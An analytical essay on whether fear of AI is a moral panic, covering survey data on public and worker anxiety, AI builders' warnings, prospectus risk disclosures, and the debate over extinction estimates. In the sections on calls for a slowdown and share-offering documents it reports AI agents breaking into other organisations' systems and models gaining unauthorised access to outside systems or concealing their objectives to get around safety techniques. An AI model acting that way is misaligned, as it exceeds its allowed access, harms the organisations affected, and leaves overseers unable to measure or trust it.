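ITIF would expect people to be calmer after another year of using AI. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, has evidence for and against this. Daily users were much less likely than non-users to say that AI made them anxious (28 against 60 percent) or angry (18 against 59 percent). But daily users' excitement had fallen by 18 points in a year and their hopefulness by 11, while their anxiety and anger had stayed about the same. The share of young people who used AI daily had barely changed, so reluctant new users are unlikely to be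 the reason.

Frequent users of AI are more afraid for their own jobs. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* draws on four waves of a Gallup panel of American workers between 2023 and early 2026. Those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job would disappear within five years, though few workers in either group thought this very likely. Frequent users who felt respected at work, or thought their employer cared about them, worried less, which suggests that people are judging their employer as well as the software.

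Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found the same thing in a survey of about 25,000 American workers. On average, people who used generative AI at work put the chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25 percent, and those who didn't put it at 18 percent. An extra ten hours of use a week went with a rise of 3.2 points, even among people of similar background in the same broad occupation. People who used AI for programming or technology design tended to be more worried than people who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by watching it do a central part of their job. (It is also possible that people whose work AI does well both use it more and have more to fear.)

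Familiarity with AI can correct too little fear as well as too much. Someone who expected AI to be dangerous may find a handy tool for writing emails, but a programmer who expected a toy may start to worry about her job when it does half her work. ITIF allows only for the first kind of change. It could reply that the programmer's fear is exaggerated, since layoffs have not risen. But then experience would have increased an exaggerated fear, and ITIF says that experience reduces such fears.

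### Coverage is still growing

In ITIF's account, the media slowly lose interest once the public has embraced a technology. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those containing both an AI term and a risk term. Their share rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, increasing particularly sharply after 2022.

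This count has the same weakness as ITIF's own count of articles about radio tags. An article that praises an AI company and mentions a lawsuit in passing could qualify, so the share would grow even if the *Journal* just wrote more about AI. The growth also has little to do with fear of losing control. Shen sorted the recurring topics into seven types of risk but could build a usable daily measure for only four: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. The category for unsafe or malfunctioning AI systems was not one of the four.

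Companies also write about AI risk more than they used to. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) finds that the share of annual reports mentioning AI risk, among those it examined, rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, and partial figures for 2026 suggest that the rise is continuing. Companies may list a risk for reasons other than fear, such as protecting themselves from shareholder complaints. In these reports, mentions of AI adoption grew steadily between 2020 and 2022, while mentions of risk lagged behind and rose sharply only later.

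Neither series has peaked. Coverage is therefore the clearest failure so far, though ITIF never said when the peak would come.

### ITIF's verdicts on particular fears

Grady and Castro also made claims about specific fears in 2023, and some of these are possible to check.

| What they wrote in 2023 | What is known now | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft did not train a speech tool by secretly listening to its users' calls | They named the public audio archive that it had used | Right |
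| Fears of imminent mass unemployment are "hyperbolic" | Hartley and colleagues find no significant effect on job postings or layoffs | Right so far |
| ChatGPT did not teach itself chemistry and only parrots existing text | Workers now use such systems for programming and technology design | Half right |
| A report linking a suicide to a chatbot repeated the old mania about novels | Families are suing OpenAI over deaths that they link to ChatGPT | Too quick |
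| AI agents themselves will not produce disinformation | Agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision | Open |
| The comparison with nuclear war will not prove valid "anytime soon" | There has been no catastrophe, but they gave no date | No score possible |

The view that fears of AI are exaggerated has held up best on jobs. In March 2023 Vice ran a headline saying that AI would affect 80 percent of American workers' jobs. Grady and Castro checked the study and found a much milder claim, that about 80 percent of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Three years later, Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI and could rule out anything close to mass displacement. Their estimates lean slightly towards fewer vacancies and more job losses, though, and other economists have found harm to young workers in some occupations.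 So the fear of mass unemployment within a few years was exaggerated, but the milder fear that AI would make it harder to start a career may not have been.

Grady and Castro were right that ChatGPT had not decided to teach itself chemistry. Their wider claim about parroting was already awkward in 2023, because elsewhere in the report they defended ChatGPT's ability against the linguist Noam Chomsky. He had written that chatbots would misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", and they quoted an answer from ChatGPT to show that he was wrong.

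The *Brussels Times*, a Belgian newspaper, reported that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Grady and Castro said the story was "dangerously implying a causal link". They compared it to claims made during the nineteenth-century panic over novels. In one case, an American paper blamed "sentimental novels" for the death of Cecile Guimaraes, a 16-year-old whose father had forbidden her the attention of young men.

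A death after a conversation doesn't show that the conversation caused it, but Grady and Castro had no evidence about this man either, only a resemblance to an old story. The resemblance isn't very close, because a novel is the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot replies to what a desperate person has just typed. Investigators can read those replies, and some families now allege in court that chatbots replied very badly. The allegations aren't proof, but they are a reason to examine the transcripts rather than the history of fiction. The question also matters to more people than it did in 2023, since one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, now turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

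Grady and Castro never said that every fear was unfounded, so problems such as deepfakes and hacking don't count against them. Their record on the fears they did dismiss is mixed, but it is better for the ones they investigated.

### The case for waiting longer

A defender of the curve can point out that concern has stopped rising. Grady and Castro wrote in the spring of 2023 that the panic was nearing its height. By that August, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and the figure has not been higher since, so the national totals fit their prediction. A plateau may come before a decline, and the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 could be the start of that decline.

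Three years is also short by historical standards. In Grady and Castro's account, alarm about the flood of printed books took hold around 1817, peaked between 1863 and 1897, and faded in the early twentieth century. People may need longer to get used to AI. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, proposes that people feel shock, frustration and depression about a new technology before they accept it, and looks for these stages in Twitter posts. Those posts can't show how everyone else feels, but it is plausible that acceptance comes late.

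ITIF's own explanation weakens this defence. It says fear fades as people become familiar with a technology, and people have become familiar with AI much faster than they did with novels. Half of American adults already use chatbots. If familiarity is what reduces fear, progress along the curve should be measured by use rather than years.

Fear of AI could still fall even though half the country already uses it. In ITIF's history of film, Grady and Castro date the height of the panic to the 1920s, when going to the cinema had been a mass habit for at least a decade. About 26 million Americans went to small cinemas every week in 1910, and British cinemas drew 21 million people a week in 1917. But this history also shows that people can use a technology for years without becoming less afraid of it.

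### Can the curve fail?

ITIF doesn't say how long any stage lasts, how far fear has to fall or how anyone should measure it. Its model also allows for fear to return, because Grady and Castro say that scandals and new features cause "micropanics" in the Deflating Fears stage. Anxiety still declines overall, according to Henwood's summary of the earlier version of the model. But while fear is rising, a reader can't tell whether the rise is a micropanic or a sign that the model is wrong.

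A fear that returns after the last stage can also count as a new cycle. Grady and Castro treat the British newspaper campaign against violent home videos in the 1980s as a case of a new technology reviving an old panic, not as evidence that the panic over film had never ended. Similarly, if people got used to chatbots but grew frightened of AI agents, someone could say that fear of chatbots had followed the curve and fear of agents had started a new one.

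ITIF's historical cases have the same survivorship problem as its comparison of surveys, because books, records and films are all technologies people had already accepted. A fair test would start with technologies people are worried about now and follow them, whatever happens.

ITIF unintentionally set up such a test in 2015. According to the Technology Liberation Front, Castro and McQuinn placed six technologies on the curve that year: drones, facial recognition, connected cars, behavioural advertising, wearable devices and the "Internet of Things" (household objects connected to the internet). Pollsters could now ask about all six, but the results would depend heavily on definitions. Among wearables, for example, smartwatches look like a success for the model, since almost four in ten American adults own one, but Google Glass never caught on with consumers.

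ITIF's evidence on film is the hardest to reconcile with its advice. In 1907 the Danish minister of justice told police chiefs to watch for pictures that might corrupt the young. The British Board of Film Censors started in 1913 with two rules, against nudity and depictions of Christ. By 1926 it had seven, which covered sex and crime. It banned the gangster film *The Public Enemy* in 1931, and authorities in Birmingham and Kent banned *Scarface* the next year. In the United States, the Motion Picture Production Code required films to promote good behaviour, respect the state and uphold "Christian values".

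Grady and Castro present these rules as the height of the hysteria, after which people realised that films did little harm. But censors had approved the films that people stopped fearing. By the time Herbert Samuel defended cinema in 1932, British censors had been cutting and banning films for almost twenty years. He may have seen that his earlier fear was silly, or he may have thought the censors had dealt with the problem. The timing fits both explanations. A third possibility is that people got used to cinema and would have done so without the rules.

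The censorship may well have been useless, and much of it now looks absurd. But the case can't support ITIF's advice to hold off on new rules until the fear has passed, because the rules came before the fear had passed. Grady and Castro write in their introduction that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict the earlier technologies, but later describe politicians who "began heavily regulating" films.

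Novels are a better precedent for leaving a technology alone, since Grady and Castro describe no comparable code for fiction. But Grady and Castro partly credit the spread of scientific knowledge for the change of mind. That is a reason to study a feared technology rather than just wait.

### Results that would decide it

The curve would be a proper theory if its supporters said in advance what would prove them wrong. Existing surveys make this fairly easy. In the table, 45 percent is halfway between the levels of concern Pew found in 2022 and 2026, so a fall below that would be much too large to be sampling error.

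| By | Would support the curve | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2028 | Fewer than 45% of Americans are more concerned than excited, while at least 60% use chatbots | Concern is still 50% or more at that level of use |
| Summer 2028 | Concern among under-30s is back below its 2025 level of 47% | It is still 55% or more |
| End of 2028 | The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk has fallen for two years running | The share is higher than in 2025 |
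| End of 2028 | Non-users who take up AI become less worried than similar people who don't | They become no less worried, or more |
| Summer 2030 | Concern has stayed below 45% | Concern is 50% or more, while two-thirds of adults use chatbots |

Comparing the same people before and after they start using AI would be the most informative, because it would avoid most of the bias caused by optimists adopting first. Researchers would have to start interviewing non-users soon, while there are still plenty of them. About one in five American non-users say they are at least somewhat likely to try a chatbot within a year.

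If concern does fall, that will confirm ITIF's account of how the public reacts, but it won't show that AI is safe, because people also get used to real dangers, as they did to cars. A survey by Hartley and colleagues allows a separate check on whether the fears are exaggerated. In March 2026, they asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years, and the average answer was 20 percent. If the workers were right, about one in five of them will have lost a job to AI by March 2028.

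## What it means that AI builders give the warnings

Many of the people who build AI, and who are best placed to pause its development, say they are worried about it, which makes the worry harder to explain as a panic. In the moral panic over the Mods, the Mods themselves did not tell the Margate magistrates that they were a danger to the country. ITIF's history describes monks who disliked the printing press and musicians who feared records, but these people were losing work to the new technology. The chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were selling AI. Industries with a dangerous product usually play down the danger. Kayser-Bril notes that even nuclear power companies always did this with the risk of a catastrophe.

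### Four explanations

There are four common explanations for the builders' behaviour:

- The warnings may be marketing, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. They should then be loudest when a company has something to sell, and experts with nothing to sell should be calmer.
- Companies may want rules that burden their rivals. They should then support rules they can already meet and resist rules that would cost them money.
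- Builders may sincerely believe in the danger but think a less careful rival would go ahead without them. Their fear should then be older than their companies and outlast their jobs, and they should keep building all the same.
- Lawyers may insist on the warnings, because investors can sue a company that hid a risk. The warnings should then be broad and appear mainly in legal documents.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. Ryan Calo, a law professor who gave the marketing explanation in Undark in 2023, thought most of the signatories were genuinely concerned. He also suspected that they liked a distant danger because a company could address it cheaply, by paying for some workshops and white papers instead of fixing its biased systems.

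### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of English. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy.

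Critics called OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and it did attract a lot of attention. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. But OpenAI didn't sell access to its models until 2020, so customers couldn't yet buy the models that the warning supposedly advertised. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes Dario Amodei, one of GPT-2's creators and now the chief executive of Anthropic, as so anxious during his OpenAI years that he kept telling colleagues their work was too dangerous to release.

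GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, and people can now run far stronger models on a laptop. OpenAI's warning about it counts as a false alarm, though a modest one about misuse, and OpenAI lost little by delaying the full release. Holding back a model is better evidence of sincerity when customers are waiting for it, as they were in April 2026, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

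### Calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing for slower development. Trent's blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), which calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, says that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, suggests that the two companies also had political goals before the midterm elections and wanted to set the terms of their own safety checks.

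The timing fits the marketing explanation, but the companies had other reasons to speak up that month. Coxon's post had put pressure on them to respond, and their agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems. Those break-ins are bad publicity, because a bank considering giving an AI agent access to its accounts doesn't want to hear that the maker can't reliably control the agent.

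The companies were less cautious in their actions than in their essays. Both took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Kayser-Bril similarly complains that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 paused.

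This doesn't show that they were lying, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing AI systems, says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. However, that excuse could justify almost anything a company does, so it is hard to refute while the race continues. It would look much weaker if the leaders who agreed on a slowdown had a reliable way to check on one another and still refused to slow down.

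### The share-offering documents

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages are about risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That part has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

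The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that warnings to investors deserve more weight than earlier ones. It says talk of existential risk had been easy branding for Anthropic for five years, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. But that liability mostly encourages companies to include risks, because shareholders can sue over a serious risk that was left out but can't easily complain about one that was described at length.

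By October Anthropic's lawyers also had little choice but to include the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), had written publicly that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. If the company had left that worry out, any shareholder who later lost money could have quoted him in court.

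The general statement about existential risk is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The specific admissions are more informative because they concern things the company has seen. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. And it admitted that its safety measures might not keep up with the competition to build the best models, which is close to the third explanation's account of builders.

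OpenAI is also preparing an offering, and its prospectus will allow a comparison. If legal caution is the main reason for such warnings, OpenAI's lawyers should write similar ones regardless of what its executives believe, because the technology is much the same.

### Asking for rules

Luccioni and LaCroix point out that licences and costly compliance can shut out small developers and people who give their models away. Amodei's proposals are the obvious place to look for a motive to shut out competitors. In June 2026 he called for outside testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and for government power to block unsafe releases (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026).

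Karpf complains that Amodei wants to require everyone to do what Anthropic already does. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for that, but so would a sincere company that had adopted a precaution and wanted others to follow. The computing threshold also weakens the charge that the proposal is meant to burden rivals, because it exempts small companies. The rivals that the requirement might hurt are other large companies that test their models less.

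A better test is whether a company supports rules that would hurt it. OpenAI does badly on this test, since it lobbied against California's SB 1047, and Altman warned in 2023 that the company would leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, without waiting for a law. Karpf doubts that this will achieve much, because bank supervisors get their power from the government that sends them, whereas these evaluators would work beside far better-paid engineers and may soon apply for jobs at the company they are checking.

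AI builders also risk little by asking for rules that nobody is about to adopt. President Trump sees no need for new AI regulation and has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

### People who gave something up

Some builders have given up jobs or risked money to give their warnings. Swoboda and colleagues write that Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, though this could have cost him shares worth $2 million. According to Alexander, Coxon probably gave up millions. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken".

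The marketing explanation fits these people poorly. Coxon resigned and said the companies were gambling with everyone's lives, which is not how companies normally advertise. ABC News reports that the companies saw his post as a chance to draw attention to their own caution, but they could have used his resignation this way without having wanted it. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what he wrote while still working at Anthropic.

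*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is an open letter, dated 8 October 2026, to the researchers Bengio had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that, until ChatGPT changed his mind, he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He thinks the companies' chief executives don't act as if they believe their own speeches, and he rejects the argument that each company must be first because the others would be worse.

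Bengio has an interest too. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing safer AI and wants to hire the people he is asking to leave. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. But nobody could have predicted in 2023 that giving up his old view would benefit him, and his life would surely have been easier if he had kept it.

### How much a costly warning proves

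Courts have long had to decide when to believe people who speak against their own interests. American courts generally exclude hearsay, but if the speaker can't testify, a court may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. This exception tests whether the speaker was sincere, and sincere people can still be wrong.

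An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a worried researcher has a 1 in 20 chance of giving up $2 million to sound the alarm, and an unworried one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Suppose also that half of researchers would be worried if AI were really dangerous, and a quarter would be worried even if it weren't. The chance that a given researcher resigns with a warning is then

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.026 if AI is dangerous, and

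0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.001 ≈ 0.013 if it isn't.

The ratio is a little under 2, so the resignation would raise an estimated 5 percent chance that the danger is real to about 9 percent. The estimate would hardly rise further if the researcher had given up more money. Even if only worried researchers resigned, the ratio would be exactly 2, because researchers are twice as likely to worry when the danger is real. A second resignation adds less than the first if the two researchers had talked to the same people and read the same reports. Anyone who counts the researchers who left should also count those who stayed and said nothing.

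Whether builders' worries reflect the danger depends partly on how they came to have them. Alexander's best evidence that Amodei is sincere is a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Anthropic did not exist then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so it is very hard to believe that he invented the danger to sell a product. But his fear also did not come from anything he saw at an AI company. Coxon had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. If worried people choose to work at such companies, their worry is weaker evidence of what they found there.

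Bengio and Hinton are more credible in this respect because they changed their minds, against their own inclinations, after seeing what the models could do. Marks has remarked that concern rises with seniority at AI developers. This might be because people grow more worried as they see what the models can do, or because the most worried people joined first.

How much weight a builder's warning deserves also depends on what it is about. An engineer who reports that a model broke out of a test has seen something outsiders can't see. The same engineer's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction is a judgement about the future, and working at the company gives only a limited advantage in making it. Former insiders don't all agree either. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was pushing aside present dangers, such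 as military AI systems that already help to kill people.

### Physicists and biologists who warned

Builders of a technology have warned about it before. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck told the American government that it could not keep the weapon to itself for long and that using it without warning would start an arms race. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned the president for restraint. Some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. The United States proposed international control of atomic weapons in 1946, but the plan soon failed, as Bengio noted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

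Many Manhattan Project scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed. They had sincerely feared a German bomb, but once they were part of a large project they found reasons to finish it.

The biologists' warning turned out differently, and the epidemics they feared did not happen. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They decided that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The American government issued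 guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the risk was much smaller than feared.

Insiders were right about the arms race and too worried about recombinant DNA. The physicists could calculate what a bomb would do, while the biologists admitted they were guessing about organisms nobody had made yet. AI builders who estimate the chance of extinction are closer to the biologists. But the biologists stopped work before they met at Asilomar, and no AI company has stopped for long. Most of the biologists worked for universities and had no shares to sell. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that it would be too late for a meeting like Asilomar once company scientists dominated a field.

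### What the builders mean for the three theories

Of the three explanations, threat inflation fits the builders most easily. Scholars of threat inflation already expect alarm from powerful people who have private information and something to gain, whether or not those people are sincere. The theory fits Altman and Amodei better than it fits Coxon, who had little power and lost money. It also requires evidence beyond a motive, because having a reason to exaggerate doesn't prove that someone's warnings go further than a disinterested analysis would justify.

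The theory of moral panics can account for insiders who left the industry. Repentant insiders make effective moral entrepreneurs, and some of the temperance movement's best speakers were reformed drunkards. The chief executives are harder to explain because they denounce something they continue to make. To treat their warnings as part of a moral panic, a sceptic needs Luccioni and LaCroix's idea of an inverted panic, in which the industry itself promotes the alarm.

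The tech panic cycle has the most trouble explaining why AI builders give warnings. Its supporters blame fear on unfamiliarity, and nobody is more familiar with AI than the people who make it. Pew found that AI experts expect more good from the technology than the public does, which ITIF can cite in reply, but many experts who are hopeful about AI also take extinction seriously. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more.

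## Is concern about catastrophic AI risk out of proportion?

AI builders may be sincere about the danger and still be wrong. All three theories depend on whether they are wrong, because each describes how people come to fear something more than they should. None of the theories includes a way to measure the danger.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's *Moral Panics* (2009) describes two similar stories of forced prostitution, one false and one true. Early in the twentieth century, American newspapers claimed that Asian conspirators were kidnapping women from farms and small towns and forcing them into prostitution. Congress passed a law against the traffic in 1910, but nobody found a single case. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Japanese army did force Chinese and Korean women into prostitution, and the Japanese government denied it. Only a search for the victims could show which story was true. Nobody can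 search for the victims of an extinction that hasn't happened, so we need other evidence to judge the fear that AI will cause one.

### Four signs of disproportion

Goode and Ben-Yehuda look for four signs that concern has outgrown the harm. Their own book supplies examples:

- **Exaggerated figures.** In 2000 Congress wrote into a law that traffickers brought 50,000 women and children into the United States each year. The government then spent millions of dollars looking for them and found very few. One group in Dallas found three in a year.
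- **Invented figures.** Justice Department officials claimed that trafficking cases had risen by 600 percent, but could give a reporter no documented numbers.
- **Neglect of equal or worse harms.** Road rage once attracted more public concern than drunk driving. It killed a couple of dozen American motorists a year, while drunk driving killed about 16,000 people.
- **Concern that changes when the harm doesn't.** Between 1937 and 1950 a dozen American states passed laws against "sexual psychopaths", typically after heavy coverage of a few terrible crimes. Nowhere did the law follow a rise in sex crimes.

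*Meth and Moral Panics, Part Two*, a post on the history of drug scares, also describes errors of classification, in which people see a real problem but misunderstand what kind of problem it is, such as when they blame a few wicked individuals for something with economic causes. Luccioni and LaCroix accuse the public of a similar error when they say that people blame a runaway machine for companies' decisions.

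### Proportionate to what?

Critics of moral panic theory doubt that anyone can measure whether a reaction is proportionate. Waddington (1995), in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, objected that Hall and colleagues had no criteria for telling a panic from a sober appraisal of a real problem. He also thought they had misread the crime statistics by confusing rates of change with amounts. If robberies rise from 100 to 200 and then to 300, each step adds 100 robberies, but the growth rate falls from 100 to 50 percent. Someone who looks only at the percentages will think the problem is easing.

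Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, replied that such critics contradict themselves. They say that nobody can weigh concern against a threat, but also that a particular reaction was reasonable given the threat, as two of them had said about LSD in the 1960s. Goode thought the evidence clearly showed that the reaction to LSD was disproportionate. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called it more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The media falsely reported that six young men on LSD had gone blind from staring at the sun. *Science* published a shoddy study in 1967 that blamed the drug for chromosome damage, and the careful refutation four years later got far less attention. Alcohol, which harms unborn children and can make drinkers feel invulnerable, caused far less outrage than LSD.

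Goode is right that researchers can show that a frightening claim is false. His comparison of LSD with alcohol is less decisive. It shows that people's worries about the two drugs were inconsistent, but they may have worried too little about alcohol rather than too much about LSD.

*Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) summarises a different objection from Ungar, that risks always lie in the future, so nobody can verify them or call them exaggerated. This goes too far as a general rule, because insurers estimate the risk of future fires every day. Garland also thinks that a sociologist can find something close to solid ground even on the size of a risk. But insurers can use records of past fires, whereas there are no records of past human extinctions, so Ungar's objection is unusually strong here.

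### The four signs in the AI debate

People exaggerate figures about AI risk, often when they repeat someone else's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his estimate as a 25 percent chance of human extinction. These are different claims, since a civilisation can suffer a catastrophe without everyone dying, though he may have said different things at different times.

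Writers also sometimes leave out the conditions attached to risk estimates. In a large survey of AI researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines came to outperform people at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports this result without that condition. Sceptics misreport estimates too. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within the next decade, then restates it as a prediction for 2030.

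Shendruk mainly objects that no data support the estimates. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likewise describes the "probability of doom" as a number people make up to avoid keeping track of a complicated question. The spread of the estimates supports both criticisms. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

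These numbers are guesses, but they aren't invented like a false crime statistic. The figure of 50,000 trafficking victims was supposed to be a count of real people, whereas Hubinger said he was giving his personal opinion, which readers can discount accordingly. Anyone who dismisses the risk is also guessing, since no data support a figure of zero.

The sign about changing concern is hard to apply. Public attention rose sharply in September 2026 after Coxon resigned, and a resignation doesn't make AI more dangerous. But some specialists had also changed their minds. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A critic can compare headlines about sex crimes with police records, but there is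 no similar check for human extinction, because it would not appear in any record until it happened, whether or not the danger was growing.

The remaining question is whether concern about AI neglects equal or worse harms. The 2023 statement did not, since it named pandemics and nuclear war. But a critic can't say whether people worry too much about AI compared with other dangers without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is.

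### Road rage or drunk driving

About 340 million people live in the United States. If *p* is the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the expected number of American deaths is

340,000,000 × *p*.

If the chance of extinction within ten years is one in a thousand, the expected number of American deaths is 340,000, about twice as many as drunk driving would cause in that time at the rate Goode and Ben-Yehuda give. If the chance is one in a million, the number is 340, or 34 a year, which is not much worse than road rage. Most people would describe either probability as "almost certainly not", yet by Goode and Ben-Yehuda's own standard, extinction could be a neglected danger at the first and an overblown one at the second.

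At both probabilities, the most likely number of deaths is by far zero, so the expected number of deaths shouldn't be read as a forecast. The calculation also treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, although humanity couldn't recover from extinction. But it does show that critics can conclude little from extinction being unlikely.

### What AI researchers say

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of its questions, about how likely advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures.

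The answers depend heavily on who gives them. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience gave an average of 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken, though the question was slightly different. The researchers are a better sample than people who chose to attend a talk about extinction. But their expertise in building AI doesn't make them good at predicting what it will do to the world, and their careers depend on AI.

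A team at University College London got a very different impression of the field when it asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that only 3.4 percent named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or jobs (7.1 percent). Another 4 percent worried about aligning or controlling AI, 2 percent about very advanced AI and 1 percent about human disempowerment, so at most about a tenth named existential risk or a related concern. About 5 percent were most worried about hype.

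Karanam's title answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". But the two surveys measured different things. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and worry more about misinformation, which is already here, just as most homeowners have fire insurance but worry more about damp or the mortgage. The London survey is good evidence that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is.

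In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But people can want a slowdown for many reasons besides the risk of extinction.

### Experts against forecasters

Applying Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation requires a disinterested analysis. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, may come closest to being disinterested, because most have no stake in AI and want above all to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together to debate the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

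One way to choose between them is to compare their past accuracy. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on long-term risks for 169 experts and superforecasters, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the shorter-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that dangerous abilities are far off, but it doesn't show that such abilities would kill people. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats as an open question whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on long-term existential risks.

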